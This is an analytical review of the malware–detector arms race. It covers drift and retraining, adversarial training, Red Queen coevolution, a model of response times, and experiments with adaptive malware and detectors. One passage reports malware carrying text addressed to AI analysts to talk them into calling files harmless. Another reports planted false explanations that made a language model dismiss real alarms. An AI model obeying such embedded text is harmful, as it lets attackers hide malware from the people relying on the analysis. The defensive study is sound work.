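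Defenders may not need to retrain on a fixed schedule. In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) looked for changes in the files themselves, which requires no labels, and retrained only when they found one. They trained far fewer models than with constant retraining, and accuracy was only slightly lower. But their models only sorted Android malware into families, and the team tuned them on the test data, so accuracy would probably be lower in real use. Because the method relies on a visible change across a whole batch of files, it could also miss a handful of variants from a careful attacker.

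### Forgetting old malware

A detector trained only on the latest files may stop recognising older malware, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. According to *MADAR* (2025), updating a detector this way also increases false alarms, and attackers can exploit this by bringing back malware that the detector has forgotten. *SEED* notes that malware families persist and reappear, and that new variants often reuse old code.

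A neural network stores everything it has learned in one shared set of numbers, so adjusting them for new malware can make it worse at detecting old malware. Immune memory is more separate. After an infection, the body keeps some of the cells that recognised the parasite, and a later infection with something else mostly recruits different cells. A list of signatures is closer to immune memory, since adding a signature doesn't alter the existing ones.

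Continual learning is meant to update a model without this loss. A common method is replay, which mixes some old files into each round of training. *MADAR* keeps both typical and unusual members of each family, so that the model retains more than the average. With replay, the company has to store old malware and keep training on it, even if most of it never comes back.

An update can improve a detector overall but make it worse on particular files. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) found that after an update, detectors missed up to 3% to 6% of the malware they had previously caught, even when the researchers had taken steps against forgetting. If an attacker has a large stock of old variants, some may evade detection again after an update without any rewriting.

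### Training on altered malware

Adversarial training prepares a detector for evasion by adding altered malware, labelled as malicious, to its training data. The detector learns to give less weight to features that an attacker can easily change. *RoMA* (2025) notes that adversarial training often makes detectors less accurate on ordinary files, but reports a method that avoids this loss when identifying who made a piece of malware.

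Retraining a detector can weaken the protection it gained from adversarial training. *REPLICANT* (2026) followed detectors over three years and measured how often attackers with full knowledge of a detector could evade it. They succeeded 99.9% of the time against an ordinary detector and 0.6% of the time against one with adversarial training. Updating the hardened detector with new files in the usual way made it better at recognising ordinary malware, but evasion then succeeded 19.4% of the time. Renewing the adversarial training with each update brought the rate back to 0.6% without making the detector worse at recognising ordinary malware.

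Adapting to drift and resisting evasion are largely separate tasks, and both need regular maintenance. A company that tests its detector against evasion only once, before release, can't assume the result still holds after the next update. *More Is Never Less* (2026) therefore attacks each month's version of a detector separately. Resistance to evasion also doesn't make a detector good at finding malware in general. Even the best method in *REPLICANT* had an average F1 of only 0.49 on unaltered files over the three years (about 0.27 without updates). The attacks in the study also stayed fixed, whereas a real attacker could learn from each new version of the detector.

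### Language models as malware analysts

Expert labelling is slow and expensive, as *Trident* (2026) points out, and language models could take over some of it. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that agents are increasingly able to reverse-engineer programs (work out what they do without the source code) on their own. In tests on puzzles from hacking competitions, the choice of model mattered much more than how it was prompted. The models had memorized some of the answers, but when the puzzles were changed superficially, they still solved most of the ones they had solved before.

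A language model can also give reasons that a person can check, whereas a standard detector gives only a score. *Identifying Adversary Tactics and Techniques in Malware Binaries with an LLM Agent* (2026) describes an agent that lists the techniques a malicious program uses. About 93% of the techniques it named were correct, and it found about 94% of those present. With GPT-4o, a model from 2024, both figures were around 75%.

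Detectors that use language models may also age more slowly. *AsmRAG* compares what a new program's code does with what known malware's code does. Its F1 score fell from 0.968 to 0.951, while the standard detector's fell from 0.948 to 0.905 in the same test. This makes sense if most of the variation is cryptic, meaning that it changes the code but not what the code does.

Whole investigations are harder. *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested 11 models on analysing 25 security incidents, and the best model answered every question correctly for only eight of the incidents. The strongest models in the test were Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025, so current models would probably do better.

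Canale tested language models on sorting alarms, the task for which analysts have the least time. In a simulated company network modelled on Google's, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms but also dismissed 31% to 44% of the real attacks. If the same rates applied to the company with 99 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, about 100 false alarms would remain, along with 55 to 68 true ones. The share of alarms that are real would rise from 9% to around 40%, but the company would miss a third or more of the malware. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how many of the original 1,099 alarms its analysts would have had time to read.

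Attackers have noticed that language models now read their code. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes four malware families, with 84 samples collected by Cisco Talos between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain text addressed to an AI analyst. The text does nothing when the program runs. Attackers include it to persuade a model that the file is harmless or not worth examining, and it can work if the model fails to separate its user's request from the file's contents. Talos found the text from FRUITSHELL, the first of the four families, copied word for word into nine other scripts from at least four different groups or individuals.

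The best of these attempts swayed the model in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. That is a poor success rate for a disguise, but attackers can add the text with almost no effort. The text has to be readable for the model to understand it, so defenders can search for it, and text meant to discourage analysis is itself a good reason to suspect the sample. Fetterman recommends keeping language models in the process but building the system to always treat text in a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

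Canale found that false explanations planted in data under the attacker's control made the model dismiss even more attacks, and that limiting what the model could decide was a better protection. In the complete system, fixed rules sent the most serious alarms directly to analysts, and Gemini 4 could close other alarms only with very high confidence. About 80% of the detected attacks reached a person regardless of the model's output. The system found 61% of attacks with about six false alarms a day. The model dismissed none of the 25 attacks left to it, but it dismissed four in three new simulations. The more serious weakness was in the rest of the system, which found only 17% of attacks of types that Canale had excluded from tuning.

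## The race between two rates of adaptation

Retraining a detector takes time, and so does replacing malware that a detector has learned to recognise. If both sides keep adapting, the outcome depends partly on which is faster. Biologists call contests like this Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she has to run as fast as she can just to stay in place.

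### What the Red Queen was meant to explain

The biologist Leigh Van Valen proposed the Red Queen hypothesis in 1973 to explain a pattern in the fossil record. He later restated the pattern in *Taxonomic Survivorship Curves*: in all or nearly all groups of ecologically similar organisms with usable data, a member's chance of dying out stays about the same over time. The chance differs between groups, but within a group an old species is no safer than a young one.

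If *N*₀ species appear together and each has a constant risk *δ* of dying out per million years, then after *t* million years about

*N*₀ × e^(−*δt*)

of them are left. With a risk of 7% per million years, half are gone after ten million years and half of the remainder after another ten.

This is odd if evolution improves species, since those that have had the longest to adapt should be the hardest to kill off. Van Valen answered that a species' surroundings consist largely of other species, which are evolving too. When one species improves, it makes life harder for its competitors, prey or parasites, and their responses cancel the improvement.

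The hypothesis has had mixed success in explaining extinction. *Reconciling taxon senescence with the Red Queen's Hypothesis* found that other species mainly influence when a group reaches its peak, while the physical environment mainly accounts for its final extinction. In *The Original Red Queen's Hypothesis*, the science blogger rpg (2010) describes how geneticists adopted the general idea to explain why sex evolved, which was not Van Valen's subject.

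The idea that survived, that opponents must keep adapting because the other side does, fits malware and detectors well. But it gives a defender little idea of how much malware will go undetected. The share could stay at a fifth or at nine tenths for years, and in either case neither side would be gaining lasting ground.

### Escalation and cycling

In an escalating arms race, both sides keep improving. Mazurczyk and Rzeszutko (2014), in *Security*, give the example of snails that evolved thick shells against crabs, which then evolved more powerful claws. A modern crab could presumably break an ancient snail's shell easily.

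In a cycle, old types come back. Suppose parasites adapt to whichever type of host is most common. Rare hosts then do better and become common themselves, the parasites adapt to those, and the earlier type, which is now rare, can spread again. Biologists call this fluctuating selection. Gandon, Buckling and colleagues, in *Host–parasite coevolution and patterns of adaptation across time and space*, treat escalation and cycling as two ends of a range, and note that some genes may escalate while others cycle. (They use "Red Queen" for both. Other biologists, including the team behind *Population size impacts host–pathogen coevolution*, use it only for cycling.)

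When a detector uses a list of signatures, the arms race escalates because old entries stay on the list. If the detector is a neural network that forgets old malware, the race can instead become a cycle in which old malware can evade detection again.

Training against old opponents should help prevent this. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs for Core War, a game in which programs share one computer's memory and try to crash each other. Each new program trained against all the earlier ones. The programs became good against opponents in general, and separate runs arrived at similar behaviour. A detector that keeps training on old malware might improve in the same way, although a Core War program has an easier job because it doesn't have to leave harmless software alone.

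### Opponents from the past and the future

If a counter-adaptation soon follows each adaptation, the infection rate barely changes, so comparing only current opponents can miss that both sides are adapting. *The evolution of bacterial resistance against bacteriophages in the horse chestnut phyllosphere* explains how time-shift experiments avoid this problem by testing one side against opponents from earlier and later dates. The method needs organisms that survive storage, such as bacteria that researchers can freeze and thaw.

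Under escalation, future parasites should do better than present ones, and present ones better than past ones. Under cycling, a parasite's success should rise and fall as the gap in time grows. Gandon and colleagues warn that the two patterns look the same over short gaps, so a brief experiment isn't enough to distinguish them.

One experiment used the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* and a phage, a virus that infects bacteria. Phages from about 14 bacterial generations earlier infected the bacteria less often than contemporary phages did, and phages from 14 generations later infected them more often. Measurements over longer gaps were also consistent with escalation.

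The review *What Can Phages Tell Us about Host-Pathogen Coevolution?* reports that in later experiments with the same bacterium, this escalation gave way to cycling, with resistance and infectivity levelling off at intermediate values. Some populations contained bacteria that resisted every phage, or phages that infected every bacterium, so the right mutations were available. These types probably didn't take over because their broad abilities reduced their fitness too much. *Host-parasite coevolutionary arms races give way to fluctuating selection* (2011) suggests that this shift may be general.

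The drawbacks of breadth seem to matter more when resources are scarce. The same review reports cycling in soil, which is a poorer habitat than the usual laboratory medium. Lopez Pascua, Hall and colleagues (2014), in *Higher resources decrease fluctuating selection during host–parasite coevolution*, found less cycling with more nutrients. For a detector, the main drawback of breadth is false alarms.

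A race can also end. *Bacteria–phage coevolution as a driver of ecological and evolutionary processes* describes early experiments, mostly with *E. coli*, in which coevolution stopped after half to one and a half rounds of resistance and counter-adaptation because the bacteria evolved resistance that the phage couldn't overcome. Something similar happens when the maker of an operating system closes the flaw that malware depends on. Cosoi counts the operating system as a third party in the race and gives the example of Obad, Android malware that used an unknown bug to block its removal. Almost no antivirus product could remove it because these products had only the permissions of ordinary apps. Antivirus makers then found a workaround, and an Android update followed, though Cosoi expected Obad's next version to have new tricks.

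In *Host–parasite ‘Red Queen’ dynamics archived in pond sediment*, Decaestecker, Gaba and colleagues looked for evidence from nature in the mud of a Belgian pond. The water flea *Daphnia magna* leaves dormant eggs there, and a bacterium that infects it leaves spores. They revived both from layers that each covered two to four years, then exposed the fleas from each layer to parasites from the layer below, the same layer and the layer above.

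| Parasites came from | Average share of fleas infected |
|---|---|
| The past | 55% |
| The same period | 65% |
| The future | 57% |

The future parasites had apparently adapted to newer hosts and lost some of their ability to infect older ones. Under steady escalation, they would have been the most successful. Contemporary parasites had only a modest advantage, doing better than past ones in 10 of 13 comparisons and better than future ones in 11. One of the two experiments, which used one parasite sample per layer instead of three, showed no significant overall effect on its own.

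Gandon and colleagues used a model with two types of host and two types of parasite to work out what this pattern implies about the speed of adaptation. If the parasites trail their hosts by *L* years and a full cycle takes *T* years, contemporary parasites do best only when the gap between samples is longer than 2*L* and shorter than *T* − 2*L*. That is possible only if *L* is less than a quarter of *T*. So the parasites in the pond must have followed their hosts closely, perhaps because they reproduced faster or had more genetic variation. Samples taken at the wrong interval can miss the pattern.

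Over the decades preserved in the pond mud, the share of hosts infected by parasites from the same period showed no clear trend. But more recent parasites produced more spores and reduced their hosts' fertility more. Similarly, the damage from malware could grow while the share that goes undetected stays steady, so a detection rate alone could be misleading.

Immune systems can lose old protection too. Gandon and colleagues cite a patient with chronic hepatitis C whose blood in 1990 contained no antibodies that could neutralise the virus from either 1977 or 1990. A year later, it could neutralise the 1990 virus but still not the 1977 one.

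Malware is easier to study this way than water fleas, because a company can keep old malware and old versions of its detector on disk. Running an old detector on new malware measures the detector's decay, and running a new one on old malware shows which malware it can no longer detect. In *Fixed Points in Cyber Space*, Schroeder de Witt, Torr and colleagues (2021) made a small comparison in both directions, using network traffic recorded at Locked Shields, a large annual cyber defence exercise in Estonia. They trained classifiers to recognise traffic between infected computers and the attackers' servers, and scored them on a scale where 1 is perfect.

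| Classifier trained on | Score on 2017 traffic | Score on 2018 traffic |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 0.985 | 0.968 |
| 2018 | 0.971 | 0.996 |

Each classifier did best on traffic from its own year, much like the parasites in the pond, but that doesn't mean the attackers had adapted to the defence. The 2017 classifier missed 0.9% of malicious traffic in its own year and 0.5% in 2018, while its false-positive rate doubled from 3% to 6%, so the harmless traffic had changed as well. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues knew too little about either team's methods to attribute the differences to coevolution.

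### A model with two response times

A simple model shows how speed affects the share of time for which malware goes undetected. All the values in it are invented.

Suppose an attacker releases a variant that no detector recognises. Defenders need *D* days to find and block it, and the attacker then needs *A* days to replace it with another undetected variant. Each round lasts *D* + *A* days, and the malware is undetected for *D* of them:

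undetected share = *D* ÷ (*D* + *A*).

If the times vary from round to round, the formula works with their averages.

| Defenders' time, *D* | Attacker's time, *A* | Undetected share |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 20 days | 20% |
| 5 days | 12 hours | 91% |
| 3 hours | 12 hours | 20% |

The first row might describe people rebuilding malware by hand, and the second might describe a rebuild loop like GTG-20006's, if each rebuild took half a day. The attacker in the second row is 40 times as fast. To get back to 20%, defenders would also have to become 40 times as fast and block every new variant within three hours of its release.

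An attacker who keeps several tested variants in reserve can bring *A* close to zero, and the undetected share then approaches 100% no matter how quickly the defenders work. But the reserve is useful only if the update that blocks the first variant doesn't also catch the others.

### Catching new variants on sight

A detector that generalises can catch variants it has never seen. Let *q* be the share of new variants that it catches on sight. If every attempt takes *A* days and has the same independent chance of getting through, the attacker needs an average of 1 ÷ (1 − *q*) attempts, and so

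undetected share = *D* ÷ (*D* + *A* ÷ (1 − *q*)).

The table keeps the slow defender and the fast attacker, with *D* at 5 days and *A* at half a day.

| Caught on sight, *q* | Average attempts needed | Days to replace a variant | Undetected share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 0.5 | 91% |
| 50% | 2 | 1 | 83% |
| 90% | 10 | 5 | 50% |
| 97.5% | 40 | 20 | 20% |
| 99% | 100 | 50 | 9% |

Catching 97.5% of new variants when they first appear helps as much here as cutting the response time from five days to three hours. So defenders don't have to match the attacker's speed if their detector generalises well enough. It has to generalise very well, though, because catching half of all new variants hardly helps.

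The standard detector in EMBER2024, with a 94.48% detection rate, would give an undetected share of about 36%. That estimate is optimistic, because the detector's false-positive rate was too high for most offices and the test used ordinary malware, most of which wasn't designed to evade that detector. Detecting something that variants can't easily change, such as the encryption of a user's documents, would be a better way to raise *q* than lowering the threshold.

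The formula also assumes that the attacker learns nothing from a failure. In practice, an attacker who sees which attempts fail can use this to choose the next one, so the attempts aren't independent. Suppose the first attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attacker learns enough from each failure to double the chance. The average number of attempts falls from 100 to about six. Replacing a variant then takes about three days, and the undetected share is 62% instead of 9%.

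Even without such learning, the formula may overestimate the time each failure takes. It adds half a day for every variant the detector catches, but an attacker who tests variants in private may know the result within minutes. If each failure took five minutes and only the final release took half a day, 99 failures would add about eight hours, and the undetected share would be 86%.

An average detection rate can also be misleading. A detector that catches 99% of variants might catch nearly everything made with most methods but nothing made with one rare method. An attacker who finds that method can use it for every later variant until defenders learn to recognise the method itself. But defenders can learn from the failures they see, as they did when somebody kept submitting HONESTCUE samples to VirusTotal.

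### How long the two sides take

Real values for *D* and *A* are hard to find because each covers several steps, and published times usually cover only one or two of them. Defenders have to discover a variant, analyse it and distribute an update. The attacker has to notice the detection, rewrite the program, test it and get it back onto the target's computers.

Ször and Ferrie's 2001 comparison of virus writers and analysts is rare in giving figures for both sides. If a polymorphic virus takes 30 days to write and three to analyze, both within the ranges they give, the share of time spent undetected is 9%. This excludes the time before anyone noticed the virus, so the true share was probably higher.

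Language models have made the rewriting step much faster, and even the manual repairs in the LLMalMorph experiments took little more than a minute per variant. GTG-20006's rebuild time isn't public. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* reports that attackers completed breaches in two to three hours and that single operators handled dozens of victims in parallel. But replacing malware after a detection may take much less or much more time than breaking in.

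Defenders' response time seems to vary widely, since a sample can take from hours to months just to reach VirusTotal. A company that retrained its detector once a month and had no other defence would take about 15 days on average to respond, even if it found and labelled every new variant immediately. Against an attacker who needs half a day to adapt, the undetected share would be 97%. In practice, signatures can fill part of the gap, since adding one doesn't require retraining.

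### If both sides get faster

In the model, making both sides faster by the same factor shortens each undetected period but leaves the undetected share of time unchanged. With *D* at 5 days and *A* at 20, the attacker goes undetected for five days out of every 25. With both sides 40 times as fast, the attacker goes undetected for three hours out of every 15.

An attacker who needs an uninterrupted day can succeed in the slow race but not in the fast one. A spy who wants to read a ministry's mail for months would have to keep replacing the malware in the fast race, risking discovery each time. A thief who needs one hour is no worse off, because the total number of undetected hours is the same in both races. So a faster race seems to favour defenders against long operations and neither side in short ones. But if a breach takes only two or three hours, even a three-hour response may come too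 late.

The model also leaves out the risk of hurrying. An attacker can release a broken variant and try again, but a security company that sends out a careless update may block harmless software on every customer's computers. The company therefore has to test updates first, which puts a lower limit on *D*.

In 2021, Schroeder de Witt and colleagues hypothesized that automation on both sides would shorten the cycle from months to hours or even milliseconds. In the abstract of a later workshop version, Schroeder, Huang and colleagues claim empirical evidence for this. But the experiments in the 2021 paper were simulations and tests on recorded traffic, which can't show how quickly real attackers and companies respond.

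More usefully, they looked for fixed points, states that the two sides of a very fast race might reach and then stay in. One candidate was a state in which attacks no longer work. They tested an existing attack method that makes small changes to malicious traffic, and after a single round of retraining, the classifier resisted further attacks by the same method.

They doubted this would last, because an attacker could make larger changes instead. Many studies assume that larger changes are harder for the attacker to make. Schroeder de Witt and colleagues argue that for network traffic they take almost no effort, since software for disguising traffic and alternative ways for infected computers to communicate are freely available. In their tests, an attack that could change many features at once fooled a classifier about 15% of the time when the changes were limited to a hundredth of each feature's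 normal spread, and 97% of the time when the limit was a tenth. The attack changed the numbers that describe traffic, and real traffic may not be able to match all of those changes.

They also simulated an attacker and a defender that learned at the same time. The attacker soon learned to fool the defender reliably, but then its success suddenly collapsed, apparently because the defender had kept training on earlier attacks. The defender recovered briefly before its own performance fell to about 0.4, on a scale where 1 is perfect classification. The team couldn't explain why it settled there, but suspected that their setup of the defender was unstable. One odd run can't support a forecast, but it shows that learning on both sides need not lead to a steady balance or a winner.

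Real attackers and defenders also share an interest in keeping the network running, which a model of a simple contest leaves out. An attacker who disrupts the network risks a shutdown that would end the intrusion too.

Schroeder de Witt and colleagues considered one fixed point plausible, which they call "Whitelisting Hell". The network allows only traffic within narrow, changing limits and drops everything else. In the model, this pushes *q* towards 100% for unfamiliar traffic, so the attacker's speed matters much less. But the network also drops any new kind of legitimate traffic, which makes it hard to use for anything its owners didn't plan for. Attackers could still get in if they learned to predict and imitate the traffic the network would allow.

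## Experiments in which malware and detectors adapt to each other

Most evasion results so far come from tests on detectors that didn't change. *LLMalMorph*, for example, tested its rewritten malware against scanners and learned detectors without then updating them. Such a test measures how many variants get past one version of a detector on one date, but not how long they stay undetected, because that depends on what the detector's maker does next.

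The model with two response times illustrates how much this matters. Suppose a test finds that 90% of new variants evade a detector, and each attempt takes the attacker half a day. If defenders need three days to block a successful variant, the malware goes undetected about 84% of the time. If they need three hours, it goes undetected about 18% of the time, even though the test result is the same.

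Testing a detector against an attacker that never changes its method can make the detector look more effective than it is. Researchers who train a detector on altered malware often test it on more malware altered by the same method. The detector may do very well on that test, but a real attacker who failed with one method would try another.

In *Whetstones*, Luo (2026) calls tests on a fixed detector "open-loop". These tests can show that adapting malware beats a fixed detector, but not what happens when the detector adapts in response. Three experiments, including one by Luo, have let both the malware and the detector adapt.

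### A packer against 56 scanners

*Getting Ahead of the Arms Race* (Menéndez, Clark and Barr, 2021) describes a six-month contest with real security products. The team disguised Windows malware from 2015 and early 2016 with a common packer, which they kept modifying, and checked in a sandbox that the packed programs still behaved like the originals. They submitted the variants to VirusTotal, which ran 56 scanners at the time, and reported the median share of scanners that flagged each variant.

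| What the team submitted | Median share of scanners that flagged it |
|---|---|
| Original malware | 81.2% |
| The same malware in an ordinary packer | 51.8% |
| First modified packer | 30.4% |
| Second modified packer | 12.3% |
| Third modified packer, first day of a week-long test | 27.15% |
| Third modified packer, fourth day | 32.55% |
| Final packer, random settings | 21.8% |
| Final packer, best settings found by a search | 19.6% |

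(The top four rows come from 200 malware programs, the next two from 500 others and the last two from a sample of 1,000, so some of the differences may be due to the samples.)

With the second modified packer, a few changes cut detection from 81% to 12%. The team designed the third version to be harder to catch, but the median detection rate jumped to almost 30%. To find out how quickly the scanners were changing, the team then ran a week-long test, producing 20,000 variants a day. The median rose by 5.4 points within three days, equivalent to about three of the 56 scanners, and had risen no further by the seventh day. Three scanners accounted for the whole improvement, and the detection rate of one of them rose by 45 points.

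About two thirds of the scanners still missed the typical variant after a week, so Menéndez and colleagues' conclusion that the scanners learn fast is true of only some of them. Most computers run only one or two security products, so how soon their owners were protected depended on which products they had. The team also gave the scanners' makers far more examples to learn from than a careful attacker would.

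The improvement seems to have brought more false alarms. Security software on one researcher's computer began to flag harmless programs packed with the ordinary packer. The team took 200 harmless programs that no scanner flagged, packed them and submitted them again. Half of them now drew alarms from at least 2% of the scanners (about one of the 56), and a quarter from at least 7% (about four). Two days later, the 7% figure had fallen to 5%. Menéndez and colleagues think some companies had adopted a bad signature and were starting to withdraw it. That is plausible, but the team has no figures from before the study, when the scanners may already have flagged some of these packed programs.

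For the last two months, the team added a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly keeps the most successful settings, mixes and mutates them, and tests the results. For each malware program, it ran for up to 20 generations of 50 variants, using the scanners' verdicts to measure fitness. Because successful variants passed on their settings, this was evolution by selection.

It didn't achieve much. The median fell from 21.8% in the first generation, whose settings were random, to 19.6% for the best variants, a difference of about one scanner. The paper credits the search with cutting detection by more than a third, from 32.5% to 19.6%. But the first generation was already at 21.8% before any selection had taken place. About five sixths of the drop therefore came from the changes that the researchers had designed into the final packer, or from the new sample of malware. (The search may have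 done somewhat better than this suggests if the scanners went on improving while it ran.)

The team also tested what the scanners had learned to recognise by blanking out different parts of 1,000 easily detected files and resubmitting them. Blanking out the packer's unpacking code cut detection from 57.1% to 20.5%. The scanners were mostly recognising the packer and not the malware inside it, much as early scanners recognised Cascade by its unscrambling routine. This would also explain the false alarms, since harmless programs packed with the ordinary packer contain similar code.

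By the end, 25 of the 56 scanners caught at most a fifth of the variants, and four caught between 60% and 65%. (Elsewhere, the paper reports a rate above 90% for these four.) Because the four had similar detection rates and improved in pairs, the team suspected that they shared signatures.

This is the only one of the three experiments with real companies on the defending side, but the team didn't track a comparison group of undisguised malware over the same months. That makes it hard to separate the scanners' response to this packer from their ordinary updates. Nobody can repeat the study, because the scanners changed during the testing. Menéndez and colleagues contrast this with a study of 12 years of spam and spam filters, in which the researchers had access to different versions of the filters.

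### Alternating attack and retraining

In a laboratory, researchers can control both the malware and the detector. Jurečková and colleagues used a random forest, a detector that combines the votes of many decision trees, and an existing attack tool that learns by trial and error which changes to a program make the detector classify it as harmless. They studied three malware families separately, using 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for each.

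They compared three defenders. The first never retrained its detector, and the second retrained it once, on variants that had evaded it. The third retrained it over three to five rounds. In each round, the tool attacked the latest detector, and the team added the new variants that evaded it to the training data. The table gives the share of malicious test files that the tool could get past each defender.

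| Malware family | Never retrained | Retrained once | Retrained repeatedly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

A single round of retraining nearly solved the problem for Mokes but hardly helped with DCRat. The number of new evading variants in each round partly explains the difference. With DCRat, the tool produced 155 in each of three rounds and then suddenly failed, so retraining would have looked useless if the experiment had stopped after the second round. With Strab, the tool produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and then 1, so the attacker recovered once before it found almost no new variants. A short experiment can easily mislead researchers about which side is winning, as it can with phages and bacteria.

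Evasion also took more queries after retraining. For Strab, the attack tool needed an average of 31 queries per success against the original detector, 80 after one retraining and 3,118 after repeated retraining. The last average probably reflects a single success, because the evasion rates for Strab fit a test set of 53 malicious files, and the 1.89% rate would then be one file.

The zeros are less certain than they look for the same reason. The other two test sets seem to have contained about 50 malicious files each, and a tool with a true success rate of 6% would fail on all 50 about one time in 20. They probably contained about as many harmless files, too few to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.1% from one of 1%. That difference matters a great deal on an office network.

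A more serious problem is that the same tool attacked the detector in training and in the final test. The tool chose from a fixed set of changes and could not add new kinds. This weakens Jurečková and colleagues' claims that the defender can "exhaust" the attacker's main strategies and that the end state is an equilibrium, meaning that neither side can gain much by changing its approach.

*REPLICANT* found that training Android detectors against an attacker gave them very little protection against changes they hadn't met. Researchers trained the detectors for 15 rounds against an attacker that had only half of the available changes. Afterwards, the attacker evaded the detectors 8.7% of the time with that half, and 91.3% of the time when it was given the other half as well.

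Another part of the same study compared detectors trained against two attackers, which both had the full set of changes but chose among them differently. Detectors trained against a greedy attacker, which kept returning to a small group of changes, missed that attacker 35.6% of the time and a more flexible one 62.4% of the time. Detectors trained against the flexible attacker missed the greedy one 16.3% of the time and the flexible one 9.9% of the time. So training against a more varied attacker gives protection that carries over better to other attackers, at least when they use the same set of changes.

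Robustness to one attack may not carry over at all to a very different one. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* trained a Windows detector on programs altered by Malguise, which cut Malguise's success rate from about 13% to 5%. An attack that directly changed the detector's input numbers still succeeded every time. That alone might not worry a defender, because there may be no working program with those numbers. But training against changes to the numbers also gave no reliable protection against Malguise, which alters real programs. The paper concludes that robustness belongs to "the model-threat pairing" and not to the model alone.

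In *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race*, a study outside malware detection, Malikussaid and Sutiyo (2025) alternated attack and defence on a simulated chemical plant. On a stealthy attack that the attacking program had discovered, the defender's F1 score rose from 0.65 to 0.89, and the time to detection fell from more than 20 minutes to three and a half. The same set of detectors scored 0.65 without the alternating training, so the gain came from the training.

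The researchers acknowledge the objection that a defender ought to improve against attacks it has trained on. They reply that their goal is a process that keeps finding and fixing weaknesses, rather than a finished detector. This is a fair defence of the method, and finding an unknown weakness is useful whatever the final score. But it leaves open whether the simulated attacker finds the weaknesses that a real one would use.

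### A defence that kills

Detection alone doesn't stop malware. In Luo's laboratory, an isolated network of identical virtual machines, a program called the hunter looked for the malware every 90 seconds and shut down what it found. At set times, the defence also searched the disk for the malware's files. Luo counted a variant as fit if it was still running at the end of a round and had completed its tasks, which included reading files and sending reports.

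Luo also built the malware. Small neural networks, trained beforehand, choose its actions while it runs. All variants share the same compiled program and differ in a settings file that controls how the program behaves. No language model rewrites any code, so the experiment tests behavioural adaptation, not generative rewriting.

| Defence | Variants tested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rules that describe known threats | 6, each at two levels of defence | No alerts, and all survived |
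| Hunter with knowledge of this malware | 9, each run three times | None survived |
| Hunter again, in a later round with a later disk search | 8, each run three times | One survived all three runs, one survived two, and six survived none |

As the top row illustrates, a defence doesn't select among variants if they all survive, because the mixture stays the same, or if it kills them all, because none is left to spread. Luo therefore adjusted the defence after the second round so that some variants would last longer than others.

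Luo concludes from the top row that blacklists (lists of known threats) in general create no selection pressure. The experiment supports only the narrower claim that a rule puts no pressure on a program it never matches. In earlier tests with commercial products, a rule for suspicious behaviour matched one feature of Luo's malware, and Luo changed the feature in response, so that rule did exert pressure. The operators of GTG-20006 likewise had their agents rebuild malware because ordinary security products kept detecting it.

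Luo notes that features specific to this malware family helped the hunter catch all nine in the second round. The result therefore doesn't show that a detector trained only on normal activity would have done the same.

The survivor in the later round got through six patrols undetected and finished its tasks. But the round lasted ten minutes and included only one disk search, two minutes before the end. The search deleted some of the survivor's files while the program kept running, and Luo acknowledges that the program might not survive another search. Three runs are also too few to reliably distinguish the winner from the variant that survived twice, since a variant with a true survival rate of 37% would survive all three about one time in 20.

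As Luo describes the rounds, the winning variant came from a sensible designed experiment, although Luo stresses that "blind selection" found the way out that an earlier analysis had predicted. Luo studied why earlier variants had died, altered the program so that more of its behaviour could vary, and then compared eight variants, including a control and one that combined several promising changes. The combination won, which confirmed the prediction. But it wasn't the offspring of earlier survivors, and Luo both made the prediction and chose the variants. The genetic algorithm that Menéndez and colleagues used is much closer to blind selection.

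### How good was the detector?

Luo's headline result is that the detector caught 93% of the adversary's activity with a false-positive rate of 3.84%, but the two figures come from different measurements. The 3.84% was measured on a machine that the detector hadn't seen in training, after 20 minutes of calibration on that machine's normal activity. In the test that compares the full system with versions missing one part or another, the false-positive rate at the same 93% detection rate is 24.7%.

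Even a false alarm rate of 3.84% is high, because the detector judges single events, such as a program starting or opening a connection. A computer that logged 10,000 of these a day would produce 384 false alarms, unless the system merged them. Luo plans to test how well the detector works when analysts can handle only a limited number of alarms, but gives no results yet.

In this experiment, the learned model of normal events, a small transformer (the type of neural network behind language models), flagged only 0.4% of the adversary's events on its own. Most of the detection came from a much simpler statistical check, which flagged 89.7% of the events with a false-positive rate of 9.3%.

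Luo also tested the detector on recordings from a US defence research programme, in which a team of professional testers attacked a network of Windows computers. Across six attacked machines, the detector caught an average of 63% of malicious events. It caught about 82% in the least stealthy attack but only 23% and 42% on the two machines in the stealthiest one. On computers that were not attacked, it raised false alarms on between 5% and 24% of events.

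Those false alarms are hard to explain. There were none on data from the same period as the training data, and Luo attributes the rise a week later to concept drift. But the rate was highest on the first of the three test days, at 23% to 24%, and lowest on the last, at about 5%. If the computers' normal activity had drifted further from the training data each day, the rate should have gone up.

Luo also argues that defenders have such a large advantage that self-evolving malware "loses before it trains". Defenders can learn from recorded activity, while an attacker has to try each change on a live target and risk discovery every time. Luo estimates that defenders have 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data.

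This argument leaves out private testing. GTG-20006's agents tested new versions before releasing them, and Luo's malware learned its behaviour on cloned virtual machines, where being caught had no consequences. The argument works better for things an attacker can't copy, such as what is normal on a particular company's computers. A detector calibrated on each machine, like Luo's, uses that kind of knowledge.

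### The experiment nobody has run

In all three experiments, the attacker's early success was a poor guide to later results. Scanners began to catch a new packer they had missed, an attack tool went from evading a detector 96% of the time to never evading it, and malware that no rule had matched was eliminated within minutes once the hunter was searching for it. A high evasion rate against a detector that isn't being updated is therefore weak evidence of a lasting advantage.

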